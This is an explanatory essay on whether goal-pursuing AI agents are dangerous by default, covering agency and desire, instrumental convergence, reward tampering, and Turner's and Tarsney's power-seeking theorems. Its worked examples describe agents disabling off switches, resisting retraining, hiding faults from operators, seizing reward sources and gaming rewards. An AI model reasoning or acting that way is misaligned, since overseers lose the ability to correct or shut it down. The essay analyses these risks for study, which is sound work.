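# Whether goal-pursuing AI agents are inherently dangerous, and whether AI can be built without desires

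## What an agent is, and what it means for a machine to want something

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its actions for their expected effect on a goal. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without settling on one definition. For most of that time, agents played board games or steered simple robots. Current agents browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long projects on their own, and the leading AI companies are working to extend them to almost every task people do. Some researchers argue that a very capable agent would be inherently dangerous, perhaps enough to end human control over the future. Others attribute the danger to bad goals, careless training or too much power, and see nothing wrong with pursuing goals as such.

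This debate concerns two questions. The first is whether a highly capable AI system that pursues goals is dangerous because it pursues goals, or only when its goals, training or powers are wrong. The second is whether an AI can predict, answer questions or even act well without wanting anything to happen in the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks it can. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), he argues that developers should be able to train AI predictors that, like the laws of physics, yield predictions without preferring any outcome.

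Whether a system is an agent doesn't determine whether it is safe. A robot vacuum cleaner has a goal and is an agent, but it threatens nobody. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) opposes building powerful general-purpose agents but allows that people might safely operate narrow ones such as self-driving cars. A machine that only answers questions isn't an agent, but it could still help someone make a bioweapon or run a propaganda campaign, because the user supplies the goal.

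### Goals, policies and utility

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action, given everything it has observed so far. One chess program may search through thousands of continuations before it moves, while another runs the position through a neural network once, but both have a policy. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps with something else. For a driverless taxi, reaching the passenger's destination is a final goal and changing lanes is an instrumental one.

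Economists and computer scientists make goals precise with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is. Suppose a delivery robot has to get a parcel across town by noon. It thinks the main road has a 0.7 probability of being clear, in which case the parcel arrives on time, and a 0.3 probability of being blocked, in which case the parcel never arrives. The back road is certain to get it there an hour late. On-time delivery has a utility of 10, late delivery 6 and no delivery 0. The main road then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the back road has 6, so an expected utility maximizer takes the main road.

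If a lost parcel instead counts as −10, the main road's expected value falls to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and the robot takes the back road. It would also take the back road with the original numbers if it gave the main road only an even chance of being clear (0.5 × 10 = 5). Somebody watching the robot can't tell whether the penalty or the lower probability led to its choice. The same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a set of beliefs about the world, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction to the field for mathematicians.

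The classical reason to think of agents as maximizing something is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent with preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles over outcomes. Suppose the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never run in a circle, small changes in probability never flip them abruptly, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion doesn't change which it prefers. Then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. An agent whose preferences do run in a circle will pay to trade A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up where it began with less money. The theorem shows only that an agent meeting the conditions behaves *as if* it maximized a utility. No real system could do the full calculation, but Bengio and colleagues still count a system that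 only approximates it as an agent.

### How a model becomes an agent

Most current agents have a large language model at their core, a neural network that takes in text and puts out text. Developers first pretrain the network on large amounts of mostly human-written text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. This objective does not depend on how the model's output affects anyone. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and some developers also train it towards a certain character. Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The model makes many attempts, and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. Levine warns that a model trained this way often does not end up wanting reward. The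 reward shapes the model during training, but the model may later pursue a different goal, especially in conditions unlike those of training.

A scaffold is ordinary program code that turns the model into an agent by sending it queries and carrying out actions based on its outputs. In a coding agent, the scaffold passes the model a task, some files and a list of available commands. The model's output names a command, the scaffold runs it, and the result (an error message, say) goes into the next query. The loop continues until the output marks the task as finished. Bengio and colleagues point out that the same construction works on a system built only to answer questions. A user can repeatedly ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out each answer, and include the result in the next question. The question-answerer is unchanged, but the whole system now pursues a goal,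 so anyone who claims that some AI "is not an agent" has to specify what the system includes.

### The components of agency

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, fully conscious but unable to move, has none, however intelligent. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness is the hardest to define. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal, when nothing about the task itself settled which to prefer. An image classifier trained purely to give accurate probabilities isn't goal-directed by this test, but it would have a preference if its developers weighted one category twice as heavily as the others.

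Bengio and colleagues themselves classify the goals of the chess engine and the language model below. The rest of the table applies their definitions.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Switches a heater on and off | Favours one temperature, by one fixed mechanism | One reading and one rule |
| Chess engine | Legal moves on a board | Favours winning over losing | Superhuman at chess, nothing elsewhere |
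| Language model after pretraining only | Text that people or programs read | None from training, though a prompt can supply a goal | Broad knowledge, some reasoning |
| Tool-using coding agent | Runs commands, edits files, may reach the internet | Favours completing its task, along with whatever else training instilled | Broad, and strong in programming |

They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most dangers of that kind. The table gives the claim some support, since only the last row scores well in every column. But the missing pieces are easy to add. A fairly short scaffold gives a language model both goals and commands. And a system that can only talk to its operators still has some affordances, because operators act on what they read.

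The components are also less separate than three columns suggest, because pursuing a goal robustly requires much of what Bengio and colleagues classify as intelligence. A thermostat can keep a room warm when a window is open or the night is cold, but it fails when someone changes the mechanism it works through. Levine imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that when the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. To keep succeeding after changes like that, a system would need some model of what causes what. Levine presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise for simple decision problems. If an agent chooses almost optimally under a wide enough range of such changes, an observer who knows its utility function can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from its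 choices alone.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents more finely, on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy (how much an agent can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is). The autonomy scale adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0, a system can act only as its principal, the person or group in charge of it, dictates. At level 3 it does most tasks alone but needs the principal for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight. Goal complexity starts at level 0 for things with no goal, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not count as agents. At level 2, a system pursues one goal through a complicated sequence of actions. At level 4 it splits a goal into many subgoals and balances them, and at level 5 it generates its own goals without limit.

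AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, gets a 3 for autonomy but only a 2 for goal complexity, because its only aim is to win. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022, gets 2 and 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model of 2024, gets 3 and 4 when it has tools to use, and a Waymo driverless taxi gets 4 on both. The chatbot outranks AlphaGo on goal complexity because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade how complicated a request a system can handle, which is closer to ability than to how strongly it favours an outcome. Their scales are more useful for deciding how much supervision a system needs than for finding out whether it wants anything. None of the four systems reaches level 5 on either scale, but agents have since become more capable. Levine reports that by May 2026 the best could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person some sixteen hours.

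### Theories of desire

We ordinarily explain what people do by citing their beliefs and desires. For example, Anna goes to the kitchen because she thinks there is coffee there and she wants some. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) follows a tradition in which a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state to bring about or ranks several such states. A mismatch with reality is a reason to revise a belief, but not necessarily a desire. If Anna finds the coffee tin empty, she should stop believing there is coffee in the kitchen, but she still wants some, so she goes to the shop.

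A prediction and a goal can take the same mathematical form. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, a goal is a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive, and the agent acts to avoid observations that are improbable under it. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is improbable under that distribution, so the creature puts on a coat. If the utility of each observation is defined as the logarithm of its probability under the goal distribution, the theory becomes expected utility maximization with an added term that values information for its own sake. An AI that stores a distribution over future observations may therefore have desires and not just predictions, depending on whether it responds to a mismatch by revising the distribution or by changing the world.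 Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough to define agency. They also require that action rest on beliefs and desires and follow coherently from a model of the world.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies the main philosophical theories of desire to language agents, in which a scaffold stores goals, plans and observations as text and a language model does the reasoning. Its best example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant began with a written backstory. The scaffold logged what the inhabitant observed, used the model to pick out important memories and draw general conclusions from them, and then had the model write a plan for the day, which could change in response to events. One backstory included the goal of holding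 a Valentine's Day party. That agent went around town inviting every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers to plan it.

In Robert Stalnaker's version of the dispositional theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner easily meets this definition, and so would a much simpler reinforcement learning system that adjusts to changes around it in ways that serve its goal.

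Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. For example, a planner's conversations over a day seem unrelated unless we take into account the party being planned. A long-standing worry is that thermometers and thermostats might pass this test too. Dennett answers that attributing beliefs and desires to a system must explain it *better* than describing it as a physical system or an artifact would, and a wiring diagram is enough to explain a thermostat. List accepts the test but treats successful interpretation as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He thinks that if agency simply consisted in being interpretable, it would depend too much on the observer.

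According to Jerry Fodor's representational theory, beliefs and desires are inner states that have a meaning, cause behaviour, and largely obey the generalizations of everyday psychology. Language agents fit this description closely, because their desires are English sentences in a file, and the scaffold feeds those sentences into every plan.

This result is harder to extend to a preference that reinforcement learning has put into a model's weights, because the party planner's desire was a line of text that anyone could read or delete. The dispositional and interpretationist tests still apply, since they depend on behaviour, but the representational test requires research on the network's internals. Some critics expect that research to find nothing. They call language models "stochastic parrots", which produce statistically fitting text with no stable inner states behind it, and they can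 point to models that give different users inconsistent answers. List replies that predicting text well may require states that work as beliefs, and he cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found neurons in language models that encode places and dates. That's a fair reply about beliefs, but evidence that a model represents the world well is not evidence that it favours some states of the world over others.

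Two theories make it less likely that machines have desires. On the hedonic theory, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a machine without conscious experience has no desires. Psychofunctionalism defines desire by its role in the best scientific account of human psychology, and language agents may be too unlike humans to have a state that plays that role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the hedonic theory because a person could act from duty and take no pleasure in it. They also discuss a distinction by the philosopher Chris Heathwood that is useful well beyond their subject of welfare. Wanting something can mean being disposed to try to get it, which is the behavioural sense, or feeling genuinely drawn to it.

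### Whether the wanting has to be real

Some writers hold that no machine has agency in the full sense, because real agency needs motivation that comes from within. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, contrasts a mechanistic conception of agency with a volitional one. On the mechanistic conception, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the ability to intervene when the two don't match, so a simple robot qualifies. On the volitional conception, which Dai takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, an agent actively makes decisions in line with its own desires, and Dai concludes that AI systems do not qualify. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) similarly separates true agency from "agentic systems", which only give the impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency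 in Humans and AI*, count even a robot vacuum cleaner as a minimal agent, but they provide some factual support for the view that machines lack motivation of their own. People set most of the end goals of present AI systems, for example by naming a destination or assigning a programming task, and the system works out the steps. Humans and other animals form and revise their end goals themselves.

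This view is persuasive about responsibility, which is Dai's concern, because someone has to answer for what an AI system does and the system is poorly suited to that role. It is much less persuasive against the arguments about danger, which need wanting only in the behavioural sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it reliably brings it about from many starting points and despite obstacles. A chess engine can beat a human player even if it has no real desire to win. Similarly, the disaster scenarios of Bengio and colleagues involve systems that, without malice or feelings of any kind, try to achieve their goals when people are in the way.

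The factual part of this view does bear on safety. If people always supplied an AI's final goals, they could at least try to keep the dangerous ones out. But Chai and Railton claim only that people mostly specify the goals, and only for now. Reinforcement learning can already leave a model with a goal that nobody wrote down. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Levine notes that hundreds of them had taken up another AI agent's goal of hacking the site. These agents got their goal from outside, as sceptics about machine agency would expect, but no human had supplied it.

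## The case that capable goal-pursuing agents are dangerous by default

If an AI system can end up with a goal that nobody chose, it matters what a highly capable agent would do with a more or less random goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist attempts to switch it off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special care. These tendencies would follow from the robot having a goal and being good at working out how to achieve it, even if nobody programmed them in.

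The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that an agent's intelligence does not determine its ultimate goals, and that agents with very different goals still have reason to seek many of the same means, including some that people need themselves or want to keep from the agents. "By default" means unless designers prevent the danger. Proponents think prevention is possible but hard, and that a failure with a sufficiently capable agent could be permanent.

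### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. The delivery robot described earlier shows why this is plausible. Better maps and faster planning would improve its beliefs about the roads and its choice of route, but wouldn't change how it ranks possible outcomes. If a programmer gave the highest utility to losing the parcel, the same improvements would make the robot better at losing parcels.

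*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. As its programmers make it more intelligent, it gets better at losing. It doesn't come to see that it should win instead, or reduce poverty, even after it learns what people mean by "good".

Carlsmith thinks we shouldn't expect very intelligent agents to end up with similar values on the grounds that some values are objectively right and would motivate anyone who understood them. He finds other reasons harder to assess, such as the possibility that intelligent agents learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them, but he wouldn't rely on them when AI systems are much more powerful than people. He also points out that the thesis concerns only what is possible in principle, so intelligence and certain goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. The thesis undermines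 the hope that any system intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be too wise to do harm, but it doesn't establish how likely an AI system is to have a bad goal.

### Why different goals call for the same means

Bostrom called an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". For example, an agent's only final goal might be to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture.

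The agent has a reason to preserve itself. Suppose it estimates a 0.9 probability of finding a proof if it keeps running, but a 0.2 probability that its operators will shut it down first. Its estimated chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Disabling the off switch would raise that to 0.9, so an agent that ranks plans by the chance of finding a proof prefers to disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death. If a more capable successor were going to take over the same goal, the agent might help its operators replace it.

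The agent also has a reason to preserve its goal. Suppose the operators plan to retrain it to forecast the weather. The agent evaluates this plan by its current goal, and a weather-forecasting agent is unlikely to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It therefore has a reason to prevent the retraining, or to hide whatever would make the operators want to retrain it. This matters a great deal for safety because people usually deal with a faulty machine by repairing it, and an agent with a faulty goal, unlike most faulty machines, has a reason to resist repair.

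Resources help too, since money buys processors and more processors let the agent search more possible proofs. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined such an agent turning the whole planet, including everyone on it, into computing resources. Even after finding a proof, the agent might use more computing power to become more certain that the proof contained no mistake. Bostrom's list also includes better reasoning and better technology, which raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal.

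Carlsmith cites an experiment in which a simple version of this happened. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barricades. After the seekers learned to climb over these with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside their room. The experiment shows that training for one thing can produce a habit of controlling resources, although it is unclear how much planning these agents did, and OpenAI wasn't trying to discourage the habit.

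A common objection is that most people have goals but don't try to take over anything. Carlsmith attributes this to their circumstances, including their scruples, the law and rivals about as capable as they are. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A much more capable agent might find many kinds of power as easy to get as that cheque.

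Carlsmith nonetheless treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. This would do harm, but the system might never consider hacking into more computers or resisting its operators. Training could perhaps make AI systems overlook such options in general. But a capable planner would have an accurate picture of the world, and it would have to overlook every time that gaining power would often help it.

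### Taking over the source of the reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a similar conclusion about agents that plan to maximize a reward signal. They start from a best case in which the developers have a magic box that displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so the problems that follow can't come from a badly chosen measure.

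The agent has to learn from experience what its reward depends on. Everything it has observed so far fits two hypotheses, that the reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number in the camera's view. The agent can easily test them by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward jumps to 1, the agent learns that its reward depends only on the camera's view, and it stops considering the state of the world in its plans.

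The agent's best plan from then on is to keep the card in place for as long as possible. People would want to remove the card, which makes them a threat to the agent's reward. More energy and stronger defences would always make an interruption slightly less likely, so the agent always has a reason to get more of both. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that an agent able to win a contest with humanity over these resources would probably do so, with catastrophic results.

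They assume that the agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses, that it doesn't start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its developers intended, and that it can act in some way to interfere with the reward. The agent must also plan to get reward. Levine warns that reinforcement learning often produces a model that wants something other than reward, which limits how many real systems the argument covers. But for a system that does want reward, the argument is more worrying than the general case for instrumental convergence, because a better measure of what people value wouldn't help.

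### What Turner and colleagues proved

Sceptics can reply that these stories project human ambition onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses this objection by examining mathematically whether, for most goals an agent could have in a given environment, the best policy keeps the agent's options open.

They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, so that a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now. The optimal value of a state, written V*, is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could collect from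 there.

A hypothetical machine can take one of two actions. The first shuts it down permanently. The second keeps it on and takes it into a corridor, from which it can enter room A, B or C and stay there for good.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the optimal value an agent could attain from it, averaged over many reward functions. They subtract the reward of the state itself, since the agent no longer has any control over being there, and they rescale the result so that it stays finite for very patient agents:

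POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the machine collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. From the corridor, the machine can choose the best of three rooms. The highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so the corridor has a power of 3/4.

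To maximize its average reward over the long run, the machine should go to whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. The corridor's reward doesn't matter, because the machine passes through only once. All four rewards come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the machine should stay on in three cases out of four. With 99 rooms, it should stay on in 99 cases out of 100. A machine designed to maximize only its next reward would not favor staying on, since shutdown and the corridor are equally likely to have the higher reward.

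The theorem itself doesn't require independent random rewards. Take one particular reward function, which gives 10 to shutdown, 5 to room A, 3 to room B and 0 to room C. A machine with these rewards shuts itself down. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of the rooms reverses its choice:

| Rewards | Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Room C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
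| Original | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Shut down |
| Shutdown and A swapped | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Stay on |
| Shutdown and B swapped | 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| Shutdown and C swapped | 0 | 5 | 3 | 10 | Stay on |

There are 24 ways to distribute these four numbers over the four final states. The 10 goes to shutdown in 6 of them and to one of the rooms in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call such a set of rearrangements an orbit. When they write that "most" reward functions favour one action over another, they mean that in every orbit at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

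They prove this with a swap that turns each reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, and never turns two different functions into the same one. So the functions that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour staying on. The swap works only if the environment has a symmetry in which the options behind one action include a relabelled copy of the options behind the other. Here each room is a copy of the shutdown state, because the machine can stay in a room for ever, just as it can stay shut down. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), proves that n suitable swaps guarantee a ratio of at least n to 1, which gives the three-to-one ratio in this example.

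The symmetry is common wherever an agent can permanently lose options. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent maximizing long-run reward would avoid being killed immediately by a ghost under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring. This tendency can also be harmless. A robot in a room with a vase would tend not to smash it straight away, because smashing it would leave the robot fewer options.

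But "most" here refers to a count that treats every rearrangement of the rewards equally, so it doesn't mean "probably". Designers choose rewards deliberately and could assign the 10 to shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find in practice. They also show that moving to a more powerful state isn't always optimal. In one example, the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal in only one case out of three, because it is usually a detour on the way to the best outcome. The theorem covers only perfectly optimal agents that can see the full state of their environment, so Turner and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

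Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that the agent be optimal and require only that its decision procedure be retargetable. Roughly, this means that whenever one setting of its parameters leads it to the smaller set of outcomes, a rearranged setting leads it to the larger set. In their version of Pac-Man, the possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. A utility maximizer is retargetable from death to fruit, and so is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1. Even a procedure that picks an outcome at random counts, since it gets fruit two times in three. A procedure that heads for the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable.

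The random procedure isn't pursuing anything, which shows how little "tending to seek power" can mean in this setting. Turner and Tadepalli make a more troubling conjecture about training. Developers want retargetable training methods, meaning ones that can produce an agent for whatever task they specify. If training methods become more retargetable as they improve, the flexibility that makes them useful will also make power-seeking more common across the tasks they could train for. The trained agents wouldn't have to want reward or come close to maximizing it.

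### Which options give an agent more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a more general result that doesn't assume an agent collects rewards state by state. His agents face decision trees, which contain points where the agent chooses, points where chance decides, and final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice point. This gives each outcome a definite probability, so a strategy amounts to a lottery over outcomes. An agent has more power at a position in the tree if it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from there.

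Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and he represents ignorance of its goals with a randomly generated utility function. The random process must treat all outcomes alike, give every region of possible utility functions some probability, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. It can otherwise take any form. He then compares several ways in which one position, X, can offer a larger set of lotteries than another, Y:

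| How X is larger than Y | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery in Y, and others besides | Chooses X more often than Y |
| X offers every lottery in Y, and lets the agent improve on each in any direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery in Y and others besides, once the outcomes are relabelled | Chooses X at least as often as Y |
| X offers every relabelled lottery in Y, and lets the agent improve on each in any direction | Chooses X more often than Y |

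Survival fits the top row. A dead agent can't affect anything, so death leaves it with a single lottery. If it survives, it can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. Money and computing power come closer to the second row, to the extent that they let the agent make whatever outcome it prefers more likely. Free information also never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

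The third row is weaker because extra lotteries may be no use to any agent. Suppose Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. X lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Although X offers more choice, an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes Y, and an agent with the opposite preference takes X. The two preferences are equally likely, so a random agent chooses X only half the time.

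Most real choices don't fit any row, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what a random agent will choose. His proof uses four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent veto one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

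An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it can veto the bad outcome, but 5/6 if it can boost a good one. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other three 0, so its expected utility is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost. Nobody can tell which position a random agent would probably choose without knowing whether easy or hard goals are more common, so neither position is more powerful in a way that predicts behaviour.

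This problem largely disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected utility maximizer, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose that gaining absolute power would give the agent a utility of 1, its best outcome, and that a failed bid would leave it with 0. If its prospects without a bid are worth 0.4, the gamble is worth taking whenever the chance of success is above 40 per cent. If they are worth 0.95, even a 90 per cent chance isn't enough. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a good guide to an AI that has a real chance of near-absolute power, but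 a poor one in a world like the present, where many actors hold each other in check and an agent would have to give up a lot to seek power.

### From power-seeking to catastrophe

Carlsmith builds these ideas into a six-premise argument about the period up to 2070. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true, then multiplies the six to get the probability that all of them are true. If each were 60 per cent, the result would be just under 5 per cent. Carlsmith estimated about 5 per cent in 2021 and had raised this to more than 10 per cent by May 2022.

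The short labels in the table below come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). Thorstad doubts that arguments from instrumental convergence support such a strong conclusion, as does the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, on somewhat different grounds.

| Premise | Carlsmith's claim | Support from the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems will become possible and affordable | None |
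| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | None |
| Alignment difficulty | It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy | Indirect |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars | Direct for the motive, none for the scale |
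| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Very limited |
| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe, destroying most of humanity's potential | None |

Carlsmith argues that people will have incentives to build such agents mainly because the agents would be useful. He says he would be substantially comforted to learn that systems without these properties could do the same work, which is one reason the proposals for AI without goals matter to this argument.

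The theorems give some indirect support to the view that alignment is difficult. If power helps with most goals, designers have to find one of the exceptions or a goal that rules out harmful ways of getting power. But neither Turner and colleagues nor Tarsney claims that training produces goals at random. Carlsmith's evidence about the goals training produces comes from cases where developers rewarded something close to what they wanted. An AI trained on a boat-racing game got points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it drove in circles to hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to the person giving feedback to be grasping an object. Developers can correct failures like these when they notice them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises, adds the precondition that some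 systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. Such a system could behave well while developers can correct it and stop once they can't.

The theorems bear directly on power-seeking, since they show why agents with unrelated goals could share a motive for it. That motive alone isn't enough for disempowerment, because one agent's gain in power needn't be anyone else's loss. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. If each would go along with any suggestion, then each has complete power over the toppings, and nobody has less because of it. Conflict starts only when they want different things and won't give way. Even if an AI system did come into conflict with people, it could lose. Carlsmith thinks people may well contain early failures and respond with recalls, new laws or international agreements. He is less hopeful if AI capabilities grow too quickly for people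 to learn from those failures, or if competition puts more cautious developers at a disadvantage.

The last premise is a value judgement. Carlsmith allows that it might eventually be right for humans to share their power over AI with conscious, cooperative AI systems. He objects to losing that power by accident, before people understand what they would be giving up.

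## The case that the danger depends on the goals and powers an agent is given

Critics of the case for danger hold that pursuing goals is harmless in itself, and that an agent becomes dangerous when its goals leave out things that matter to people or when people give it more power than it can use reliably. Carlsmith thinks the law and rivals help to keep most people from seizing power. Both would restrain a highly capable AI agent less than they restrain people, so a lot would depend on whether the agent had scruples.

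### How far an agent would go for power

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers often conflate under the name "instrumental convergence". The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power. The strongest is that they will probably pursue enough power to leave humanity permanently powerless if they succeed. The argument for catastrophe requires the strongest claim, but many statements of instrumental convergence assert only the weakest.

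Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even when money would serve one goal, whether a person goes after it depends on everything else the person wants. Thorstad does pursue money in moderation, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people seek great power at the price of serious harm to others, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity, which most people would find unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

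Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that the same is true of states. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of the people who live in them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the frightening scenarios to picturing an agent as a single optimizer, with one overriding goal that determines all its instrumental goals. Humans and other evolved creatures don't have a single utility function of that kind.

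But having several goals does not by itself make an agent safe. If an agent's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, one utility function describes all its trade-offs, however many goals it has. An agent that wanted mathematical proofs, elegant bridges and cheap electricity would still have no reason to spare people who got in its way. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of what his other goals are and how much he cares about them. The disagreement is therefore about whether training will give AI agents a strong enough concern for people.

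### How bad the goals would have to be

People who expect an AI catastrophe often argue that many misaligned agents will soon be deployed, and that such agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" is too broad a term. An agent that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten anybody. A catastrophe requires an agent that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or one that values something else so much that it outweighs that concern.

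For example, an agent might assign −1,000 to the disempowerment of humanity and +1 to each new mathematical proof. If seizing the world's computers would disempower humanity but produce a million proofs, the agent would seize them. If it instead valued each additional proof less than the last, so that their total value never reached 1,000, it would not disempower humanity for any number of proofs. An agent can therefore care about people and still be dangerous, depending on how much value its other goals can add up to.

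Two well-known training failures give some reason to expect bad goals. In reward misspecification, developers reward something that differs from what they want, as with the boat-racing AI. In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that works during training but leads to unwanted behavior elsewhere. For example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

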